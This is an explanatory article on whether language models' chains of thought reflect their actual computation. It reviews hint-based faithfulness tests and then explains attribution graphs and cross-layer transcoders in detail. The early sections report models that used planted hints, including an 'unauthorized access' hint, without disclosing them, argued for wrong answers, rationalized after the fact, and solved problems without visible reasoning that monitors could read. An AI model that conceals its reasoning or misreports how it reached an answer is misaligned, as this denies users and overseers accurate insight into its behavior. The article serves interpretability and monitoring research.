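# Attribution graphs as evidence about whether a language model's stated reasoning is its actual reasoning

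## Stated reasoning and actual computation

A large language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Users read this text to check the answer, and AI developers read it for signs of cheating or deception, so it matters whether the model reached its answer in the way the text describes. One tool for finding out is an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal steps that led the model from one prompt to one small piece of its output. Researchers have compared these graphs with written reasoning since March 2025. The older and still more common method is to change the question and see what happens to the answer, without examining the model's internal steps.

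### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a string of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the string and runs the model again. This process produces both the chain of thought and the answer that follows it, one token at a time.

The network consists of layers, often several dozen of them. At each token position the model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, which holds what the layers so far have worked out about the text. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads it and adds to it twice. Leaving out some rescaling, and writing $x$ for the residual stream:

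$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attention}(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x')$$

The attention step moves information between positions. For example, it can carry a name from the start of a paragraph to a later pronoun that refers to it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step works on each position separately, passing the vector through many simple units called neurons and adding the result back to the vector. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Because layers only add to the stream, a later layer can use what any earlier layer added, which is why one can hope to trace an output back to its sources.

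A model's activations are hard to interpret because most neurons don't stand for a single thing. The same neuron may be active on academic citations, Korean text and web addresses. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has far more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. The patterns seldom interfere with each other because any given text involves only a few of the concepts. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sort of dictionary, to describe the model's activity in terms of a much larger set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at once. A person can often name what a feature represents, such as "mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge", but by no means always.

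### Faithful is different from correct

A chain of thought is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the answer. A faithful chain can still lead to a wrong answer, for example when a model leaves out a carried digit in a sum and its written steps show the same omission.

A model can give a correct answer that its stated reasoning does not support. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet working on a competition problem, which was to find the positive integers $n$ for which $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has a solution in positive integers. The model correctly answered that only $n = 1$ works. Its chain of thought tried a single set of numbers for $n = 2$, found that they failed, and then ruled out every larger $n$ after what it called a careful examination of the constraints. The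 chain contains no such examination, and in a separate conversation the same model called the step an obviously invalid deduction. The written argument therefore cannot be how the model arrived at the correct answer.

A chain of thought can contribute a lot to a model's answer, or little or nothing. Training on problems with checkable answers usually rewards the final answer, and Arcuschin and colleagues note that it gives no incentive for sound intermediate steps or for writing down the reasoning the model really used. But every token of the chain becomes input for the tokens after it. A single pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, so a calculation with too many successive steps for one pass has to rely on the text of the chain.

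### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues published the basic behavioral test in 2023. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint in the prompt that points to a different option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably changed its answer, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. The score is the share of these switches in which the chain of thought mentions the hint.

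In 2025 Anthropic ran this test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Some of the hints were mild, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored option A, or fake metadata containing the answer. Others were meant to look improper. In one, the model was told that it had gained unauthorized access to the system, given the answer, and left to decide whether to use it.

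Averaged across hint types, Claude's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the model had used it, and R1's did so in 39%. For the class of hints that included the unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains that omitted the hint were on average much longer than the ones that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

The researchers also tried to make Claude's chain of thought more faithful through training. They rewarded Claude for solving hard math and coding problems, on the theory that a model that relies more on its chain of thought will put more of its real reasoning there. The share of hints it mentioned rose at first, then leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on the other. In another experiment, they rewarded models for picking wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this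 in more than 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in their chains of thought less than 2% of the time. They often argued at length that the wrong answer was right.

Anthropic acknowledged that the study used contrived quizzes, with questions easy enough that the models did not need a chain of thought to answer them.

The exact percentages also vary across models and studies. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint. The share of hints mentioned ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and training method predicted the share better than model size did. R1, one of the 12, mentioned the hints more often than it had in Anthropic's study.

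Some of that gap may come from how the chains are judged. A judge, usually another language model, has to decide whether a chain relies on a hint or only refers to it in passing. In a companion analysis, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points. For hints in which the user suggests an answer, agreement between methods was as low as κ = 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

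Hints that point to the correct answer introduce another error. Such a hint can only change the answer to a question the model first got wrong, and a model sometimes gets the question right on a second try without using the hint. The test then counts the chain of thought as unfaithful even though the hint had no effect. Wrong hints largely avoid this problem. Even allowing for these errors, it seems safe to conclude that models leave out some of the hints that change their answers, and that how often they do so varies a good deal between models.

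### Newer models

Whether a model discloses its use of a hint seems to depend largely on how much work the hint takes to use. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) repeats an experiment that Emmons and colleagues ran on Google's Gemini models a year earlier, this time with eleven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A simple hint gives the answer directly, while a complex one has to be decoded first. All eleven models followed simple hints, often without mentioning them. With complex hints, most models followed the hint without mentioning it only about as often as they picked the same option with no hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints but disclosed nearly all of them. The likely reason is that a model needs to write out its reasoning to decode a complex hint, so the hint appears in that reasoning.

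Results on the newest commercial models are harder to interpret because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now mostly show outside users a summary of the chain of thought instead of the chain itself. The chain may mention the hint even if the summary does not, so a low score on a summary is weak evidence about the chain. Young's data, which come from models that do expose their reasoning, give some idea of how much can be lost between one text and the next. A keyword search found an acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgment. Another explanation is that a short answer has less room for a keyword than a long trace.

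### Asking the question both ways

In hint tests, the experimenter plants a hint. Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether unfaithful reasoning also occurs without one. They asked 15 models questions such as whether one place lies south of another, and then, separately, the same question with the places swapped, so that the correct answer to one is Yes and to the other No. They used 4,834 such pairs and collected ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors fitted a general bias towards Yes or towards No on questions of that type.

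For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave reasoning that looked reasonable for each of two questions but inconsistent when compared. Asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, the model reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and answered No in 198 of 200 runs. The same reasoning implies a Yes when the two places are swapped, but the model answered No to that question in 126 of 200 runs, in one case arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

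OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at about 13%. R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning had 0.04%, or two pairs. These same two models failed to mention most of the hints in Anthropic's study. The results don't contradict each other, because the denominators differ. Anthropic's percentage covers only cases where a hint changed the answer, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all pairs, including the many in which nothing went wrong. Their rates also fell as they removed ambiguous pairs, from a range of 3.2% to 19.6% in earlier versions of the work to 0.04% to 13.5% in the version published in 2026, after five rounds of removal.

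The researchers call the pattern implicit post-hoc rationalization, meaning that the model first leans towards Yes or No and then produces an argument to fit. They also take seriously a more innocent explanation, that the wording of a question may affect which facts the model recalls, and the answer then follows from those facts as the chain describes. In a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs, the two chains used consistent facts but argued from them differently, so recall can't explain those cases. In a median of 52%, only the facts differed. The researchers suspect motivated selection in those cases too, because the model gets the fact right in one version and wrong in the other. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity, which could partly detect the lean before the reasoning began. This suggests that the lean comes first, but they call the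 evidence preliminary, and they treat consistent behavior as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful chain. For about half of the cases, then, the text doesn't show whether the model was rationalizing or misremembering.

### What the answer alone cannot settle

Hint tests have the same gap. They show that the answer depends on the hint, since removing the hint changes the answer, but they don't show which steps the model took to get there. For example, a user might suggest that the answer to a calculation is 4, and the model might write half a page of arithmetic that arrives at 4. The model may have ignored its own arithmetic and copied the 4 at the end. It may have done the arithmetic until it reached a doubtful step, then used the suggestion to settle that step. Or it may have started from 4 and worked backward to find intermediate numbers that fit. The written arithmetic could be the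 same in all three cases. Even a chain of thought that mentions the hint may misdescribe the rest of the computation.

The tester also has to know in advance what to look for. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that a hint setup plants one known cue and measures one predefined behavior. The paper's own experiments varied prompts more freely and found chains of thought that left out important parts of a model's decision without stating anything false.

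*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, argues that most practical purposes don't require establishing faithfulness. They require monitorability, the degree to which an observer can tell from the text or other evidence what a model is doing, such as whether it is about to cause harm. In support of this view, reading chains of thought has exposed models that were gaming their training tasks. The argument is good as long as the model writes down the reasoning that matters.

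Newer models need to write down less of their reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models reached only about 6 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The trend will probably continue, because OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, which developers are always trying to improve. The trend also makes the result on complex hints less reassuring, because a later model may be able to decode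 in its layers a hint that an earlier model had to decode in writing.

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for examining a model's layers directly, called circuit tracing. It replaces the model's MLP layers with transcoders, networks that imitate those layers using features a person may be able to interpret. It then calculates, for one prompt and one output token, how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. The result is an attribution graph. An investigator can check the graph for the steps described in the chain of thought. Anthropic did this with a model whose chain of thought described calculating a cosine, and found that the model had worked backward from the answer the user suggested.

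## How an attribution graph is built

An attribution graph has to show how much each step of a model's computation contributed to later steps. Most of a language model only adds and rescales vectors, so these contributions are fairly easy to work out there. They are harder to work out in the MLP layers, where each neuron adds up its inputs and then puts the sum through a nonlinear function, which in the simplest case turns negative sums into zero. The effect of one input on a neuron therefore depends on all the other inputs. A layer can have thousands of neurons, and because of superposition a single concept may involve many of them.

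In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda got around this by tracing the computation through transcoders instead of the MLP layers. Others had already proposed transcoders but had not explored them in detail. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues extended the method and applied it to two Anthropic models: a small 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the commercial model that worked backward from an answer the user had suggested.

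### Transcoders

A transcoder receives the same input as an MLP layer, and training pushes its output towards the layer's output. The training also penalizes activity, which keeps most features inactive on any one input. In the version that Dunefsky and colleagues used, with $x$ for the input to the MLP layer:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

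ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero, and $z$ lists how active each feature is. Each feature has two vectors of its own. Its encoder vector, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, determines when it is active: the better the input lines up with this vector, the higher the activity. Its decoder vector, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is what the feature adds to the output, multiplied by its activity. Training minimizes

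$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the error of the imitation, the second is the total activity of the features, and $\lambda$ sets the second term's weight relative to the first.

An older kind of dictionary, the sparse autoencoder, has the same structure but learns to reproduce its own input. It can show which concepts are present before an MLP layer and which are present after it, but to connect the two an investigator still has to go through the neurons in between. Transcoder features take the place of the neurons. At a single token position, the direct contribution of a feature in one layer to a feature in a later layer is

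$$(\text{activity of the earlier feature}) \times (\text{its decoder vector} \cdot \text{the later feature's encoder vector})$$

The first factor changes with the prompt, but the second is fixed after training, so a researcher can compute it without running the model on any text.

In one blind comparison, transcoder features were about as interpretable as the features of a sparse autoencoder. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each kind from a model with 410 million parameters, without knowing which kind they were looking at. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the sparse autoencoder features interpretable.

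They also tried to infer what some features respond to using only their connections, not the text that activates them. One feature in the small language model GPT-2 received input from features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening parenthesis. They guessed that it was active on semicolons inside academic citations. They then checked the text and found that it was, in examples such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". This is a single case, but a fairly demanding test of whether the connections mean anything.

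### Writing to many layers

When each layer has its own transcoder, the same concept tends to appear repeatedly in the graph. In many models the vectors in the residual stream get larger from layer to layer, so what an early layer wrote becomes relatively small unless later layers keep amplifying it. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature each time a layer amplifies it, and all of these features end up in the graph.

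Ameisen and colleagues therefore used a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature still reads from the residual stream at one layer, but it can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later layer. With $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the activity of the features there is

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^\ell)$$

where JumpReLU returns its input unchanged above a threshold and returns zero below it. The imitation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

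$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

A feature in layer 3 of an 18-layer model has one encoder vector but a different decoder vector for each layer from 3 to 18. Because features from several layers together reproduce any one output, all of them have to be trained together.

The training again balances two terms. The first is the squared error between the true MLP outputs $y^\ell$ and the imitations, summed over layers:

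$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2$$

The second is the sparsity penalty, where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ stands for all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose:

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c \cdot \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert \cdot a_i^\ell\right)$$

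The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1. A very active feature therefore adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty is close to a count of the active features. Each activity is multiplied by the size of the feature's decoder vectors because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making every activity tiny and every decoder vector huge.

Researchers want a graph that is readable and matches the model's own steps. Error and sparsity are stand-ins for this goal that are easy to optimize. In *CLT-Forge*, a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) tried optimizing one measure of graph quality directly (the replacement score, defined below) and got unstable, noisy results.

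For the largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained on each model, the figures were:

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Normalized reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Average number of features active per token | 88 | 235 |

Haiku's dictionary has three times as many features as the research model's and uses more of them at once, but its error is almost twice as large. Haiku is the more capable model, so its dictionary presumably has more to imitate. The difference matters because the best-known chain-of-thought results come from Haiku, while most of the quality measurements in the rest of this section come from the research model.

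Training a dictionary of features takes a lot of computing time, but an academic group can manage it. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, and 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version about 3,844 hours. Draye and colleagues trained about a million features for Meta's Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight such chips.

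### The replacement model

The simplest use of a trained cross-layer transcoder is to run it in place of the model's MLP layers, which produces the replacement model. At each MLP layer, the software computes the activity of that layer's features from the layer's input, then replaces the layer's output with the sum of the contributions from these features and those of all earlier layers. Attention works as usual.

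The replacement model is a rough copy of the research model. Each layer's imitation is slightly off, so the next layer's features receive input unlike anything in the transcoder's training data, and the errors compound. With the 10-million-feature dictionary, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the research model's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. To exclude easy tokens, the researchers kept only prompts on which the research model's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Even so, a copy that often predicts a different token is a poor basis for explaining the original's predictions.

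### Correcting the copy for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues solved this by building a separate copy, called a local replacement model, for each prompt they want to study. Each copy is correct for its own prompt and possibly no other.

They first run the original model on the prompt and record three things. The first is the attention patterns, which are the weights that determine how much each token position takes from each earlier one. The second is the normalization denominators, the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream to keep its size under control before each step. The third is the true output of every MLP layer. They then run the transcoder features in place of the MLP layers, as before, but hold the attention patterns and denominators at their recorded values. At every layer and token position they also add an error term, which is whatever the transcoder got wrong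 there:

$$e^\ell = y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$$

With these corrections, the local replacement model's internal activity and output are identical to the original model's on that prompt. Arithmetic guarantees this match regardless of the quality of the features. A transcoder that always output zero would match just as well, because the error terms would supply the whole of every MLP output. The important measure is therefore the share of the MLP outputs that comes from the error terms.

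Holding the patterns and denominators fixed has another benefit, which is that it makes the interactions between features linear. An attention head at position $c$ computes

$$\sum_{c' \le c} \alpha_{c' \to c}\; W_{OV}\, x_{c'}$$

where $x_{c'}$ is the (normalized) residual stream at position $c'$, $W_{OV}$ is a fixed matrix belonging to the head, and the weights $\alpha$ are the attention pattern. Ordinarily this is nonlinear, because the weights themselves depend on the residual stream in a complicated way. Once they are constants, the head only multiplies vectors by fixed matrices and adds them up. Division by a fixed denominator is linear too. The MLP neurons are gone, and each feature simply adds a multiple of its decoder vector to the stream. The only nonlinear operation left is the threshold that decides whether a feature is active. If the activity of one feature doubles, its direct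 contribution to any later feature's input doubles as well, regardless of what else is going on in the model.

As a result, the graph can show what information attention moved from one position to another, but not why. The two models can also match exactly on one prompt and still react differently to a change. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. They rely on experiments in the original model to find out how far the two models differ.

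### Nodes and edges

The local replacement model gives the attribution graph its nodes, and *Circuit Tracing* distinguishes four kinds:

- Output nodes stand for candidate next tokens. The graph includes as many as it takes to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten, though in the cases studied fewer than three were enough.
- Feature nodes stand for the features active at each token position. The same feature can appear at several positions.
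- Token nodes stand for the tokens of the prompt.
- Error nodes stand for the error terms. They have no inputs, because nothing in the transcoder explains where they come from.

An edge runs from a source $s$ to a target $t$, and its weight is the direct contribution of the one to the other:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is what Ameisen and colleagues call a virtual weight, because it isn't stored anywhere in the model. It has to be worked out from the vectors of the two features and everything that lies between them. For a source in layer $\ell_s$ and a target in layer $\ell_t$:

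$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\!\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\; W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

The formula extends Dunefsky and colleagues' product of a decoder vector and an encoder vector by summing over all the layers that the source writes to before the target reads, and by including the matrix $J$. This matrix covers every linear route from the source's token position to the target's, whether directly along the residual stream or through one or more attention heads. Token and error nodes have similar formulas, which use the token's or error term's own vector in place of the decoder vectors.

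Because everything between features is linear, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its pre-activation, the number that the threshold applies to:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1.5 and three incoming edges. The first comes from a source with activity 4 and a virtual weight of 0.5, so it contributes 2. The other two contribute 0.7 and −0.9. The pre-activation is 1.8, which is over the threshold, so the feature is active. Without the first source, it would be inactive. The third source lowered the pre-activation. In the local replacement model, these contributions fully account for the pre-activation, but in a network that is still nonlinear, there are several ways to divide the credit among inputs, and none is clearly right.

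Real features have many more inputs, most of them small. In one of the paper's examples, the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph contains a feature that promotes "DA". In the interactive version of the graph, this feature's three largest inputs are a feature for the word "digital" (0.098), a feature for "analytics" (0.083), and an error node (0.071).

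To compute the edges, the software runs one backward pass for each output and feature node. This is the same kind of calculation that training uses to find how a change in one part of a network would affect another. The amount of computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of active features. For long prompts, researchers can start from the output and compute inputs only for the nodes that matter most. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents an open library that does all this, tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

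### Adding up the paths

Edges measure only direct effects. Much of a token's effect on the output is indirect, passing through one feature after another, so researchers also need a measure that covers every path.

To get one, they take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide it by the total weight entering the same target, so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. From here on, $A$ stands for the matrix of these normalized weights, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The strength of a path is the product of the weights along it. The entries of $A^2$ then give the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, those of $A^3$ the total for three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix adds them all up:

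$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The sum comes to an end because edges only run forward through the model, so no path can go on forever.

A small invented graph shows how this works. A model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The normalized inputs to the output "Austin" are 0.5 from a "Texas" feature, 0.25 from a "say a capital" feature, 0.125 directly from the token "Dallas", and 0.125 from an error node. The "Texas" feature gets 0.75 of its input from "Dallas" and 0.25 from the same error node. The "say a capital" feature gets all of its input from the token "capital". The influence of each node on "Austin" is then:

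| Node | Direct ($A$) | Through one feature ($A^2$) | Total ($B$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Token "Dallas" | 0.125 | 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Token "capital" | 0 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Error node | 0.125 | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 | 0.25 |

"Dallas" has a small direct edge but as much total influence as the "Texas" feature, since most of that feature's contribution comes from "Dallas". If a graph has several output tokens, each node's influence is an average over them, weighted by their probabilities.

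A drawback of taking absolute values is that a feature pushing strongly against "Austin" gets as much influence as one pushing equally hard for it. A high number means that a node mattered, but one has to check the signed edges to see in which direction.

### Two scores for a graph

Every path starts at a token or an error node, because these are the only nodes without inputs. Their influences on the output therefore add up to 1. In the toy graph, "Dallas" has an influence of 0.5, "capital" has 0.25 and the error node has 0.25. The replacement score is the tokens' share of the total, here 0.75.

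The completeness score is more lenient. It asks, for each node that has inputs, what fraction of those inputs comes from tokens and features and not from error nodes, and then averages these fractions, giving more weight to nodes with more influence. In the toy graph the fractions are 0.875 for "Austin", 0.75 for "Texas" and 1 for "say a capital". With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the average is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.875 + 0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 1}{1 + 0.5 + 0.25} \approx 0.86$$

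The two scores differ because the error node contributes to "Texas". In the completeness score, the edge from "Texas" to "Austin" counts as fully explained, since "Texas" is a feature. In the replacement score, a quarter of that edge counts as unexplained, because a quarter of the input to "Texas" comes from the error node.

The replacement score seems to me the more relevant of the two for checking a chain of thought, where the question is usually how the model reached its answer from start to finish. The score also limits what one can conclude when a chain of thought describes a step that doesn't appear in the graph. If error nodes hold a quarter of the influence, the step may be in that quarter.

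Scores from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on the prompts. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for their GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues give lower scores, 0.61 and 0.80, for an example graph from their research model. But one of Draye and colleagues' example prompts is very simple: 'The opposite of "large" is'.

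### Pruning

A complete graph is too large to read. With around a hundred active features per token, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Researchers therefore prune the graph in two stages. First they rank the nodes by influence on the output and keep the top ones until they reach a set share of the total, by default 80%. Then they score each remaining edge by its normalized weight times the influence of its target, and keep the top edges until they reach 98% of what is left. Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand to make the graphs small enough to work with while keeping the important paths.

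Everything that pruning removes counts as error, to avoid inflating the scores. Removing the "say a capital" feature from the toy graph, for example, would move its 0.25 to error and lower the replacement score from 0.75 to 0.5.

For one prompt, another invented acronym, the trade-off looked like this:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
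| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it much easier to read but lowers its completeness by 0.17. Cutting it further to 27 removes only 28 more nodes and lowers completeness by another 0.12. The default settings generally reduce nodes by a factor of about 10 and edges by a factor of about 500, but graphs for longer prompts can still have hundreds of nodes.

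### Cross-layer or per-layer?

The same procedure works with per-layer transcoders, which are simpler to train, and with the model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer and per-layer transcoders with 10 million features each on the research model. They concluded that switching to cross-layer transcoders improved the graphs more than any other change they made.

The clearest gain from a cross-layer dictionary is shorter paths. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark", the per-layer graph has a path of seven consecutive features that all represent Copenhagen. In the cross-layer graph, features in the first layer replace the whole chain. In graphs of this kind, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer dictionary and 3.7 with the per-layer one.

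In another example, the cross-layer graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and the per-layer graph 0.37, although their completeness was almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78. Path length probably explains most of the difference in replacement score. If each step back through a graph loses about a fifth of the influence to error nodes, a longer path loses more in total. With the path lengths above, $0.80^{2.3}$ is about 0.60 and $0.78^{3.7}$ is about 0.40, close to the two replacement scores. Those path lengths come from a different prompt, so the agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that per-layer dictionaries do almost as well at each step and need more steps.

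Cross-layer transcoders have more decoder vectors than per-layer ones, by a factor of roughly half the number of layers in the model. But Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders performed as well or better for the same training compute, because they need fewer features to reach a given quality. This advantage may not hold for every kind of model or measure. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that the two kinds preserved an image classifier's behavior about equally well when swapped into it.

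A more serious objection is that shorter paths can be wrong. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforce each other through several layers. The cross-layer graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the original model might work this way, in which case the cross-layer graph is simpler but less accurate.

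Training may encourage a cross-layer transcoder to skip intermediate steps. The sparsity penalty increases with each active feature, so it is lower when one feature writes the final result to a late layer than when two features represent an intermediate step and then the result. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a one-week project, showed that cross-layer transcoders can learn to skip computation this way. It also found preliminary evidence from real language models that cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different accounts of the same behavior. A model might therefore go through two steps and report both truthfully, but the graph might show only one, making the accurate report look unfaithful.

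## How a person reads a graph and how long it takes

Software can build and prune an attribution graph, but it leaves the features unnamed. Each feature has a number, a layer, a token position and edges to other nodes. Before comparing the graph with a chain of thought, an investigator has to work out what the features represent, group them into steps, and decide which steps matter.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, demonstrate this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which correctly completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorized the completion from similar sentences in its training data.

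### Labeling the features

For each feature, the investigator looks at passages where it is active, with the relevant tokens highlighted, and at the tokens it makes more or less likely to come next. Features in early layers are usually easy to label because they are active on a particular word or a few related words. Many features in late layers are also easy because they promote a particular token, and researchers give them labels such as "say Austin". Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and the investigator may also have to look at their neighbors in the graph.

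Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, give examples from nearly the same prompt in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2:

| Label | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Texas | Active on "Texas" and on the names of Texan cities and counties; promotes "Texas", "TX" and "Texan" |
| Say a capital city | Active on words like "in" and "the" before place names; promotes "Washington", "Beijing" and "Canberra" |
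| Say "governor" | Active on the names of states; promotes "governor" |
| Capital (economics) | Active on "capital" in passages about loans and markets |

The first two labels fit a two-step account of the answer. The economics feature is presumably active only because the prompt contains the word "capital", and the governor feature relates to states but not to the question.

A single prompt can easily suggest the wrong label for a feature. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, describe a Gemma feature that looks like a detector for "is" because it is active on that word at the end of the Dallas prompt. On other prompts it was also active on "as" and "the", and by far most strongly on a "the" right before "capital". They concluded that its role is to promote the word "capital".

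Reading many passages may still not be enough to label a feature correctly. Addition is unusual because researchers can check a label exactly, by plotting a feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on text alone. For example, one feature is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. In the text examples a number ending in 5 came next, so they thought the feature represented any sum ending in 5, but such a feature would also be active on 2 + 3. They had confused a step in the calculation with its result, which is a serious mistake when checking a model's account of its steps. They expect labels to be worse in areas like refusals, where there are dozens of similar features and no such plot to check them against.

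### Grouping features into steps

A graph often contains several features that do almost the same job, and the investigator combines them into a supernode. Ameisen and colleagues have no fixed rule for grouping. Depending on the claim they are examining, they group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens, or have similar edges. They generally want the features in a group to promote one another and to push later features in the same direction.

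One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph is active on passages about law and government in Texas. Only the Texas part is relevant to this prompt, so it makes sense to treat the feature as a Texas feature here. On a prompt about a court case, it might belong in a different group.

Polysemantic features, which are active on several unrelated things, require more judgment. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how their research model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", their Michael Jordan group included a feature that is more strongly active on the word "synergy". They included it because part of what it represents is relevant to the prompt. This is sensible, but it gives the investigator a lot of freedom. Someone who expects to find a Texas step could probably justify including almost any feature that is sometimes active on Texas.

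Once the groups exist, software can compute the edges between them. For a source group $S$ and a target group $T$, the weight is

$$\frac{\sum_{t \in T} f_t \sum_{s \in S} A_{ts}}{\sum_{t \in T} f_t}$$

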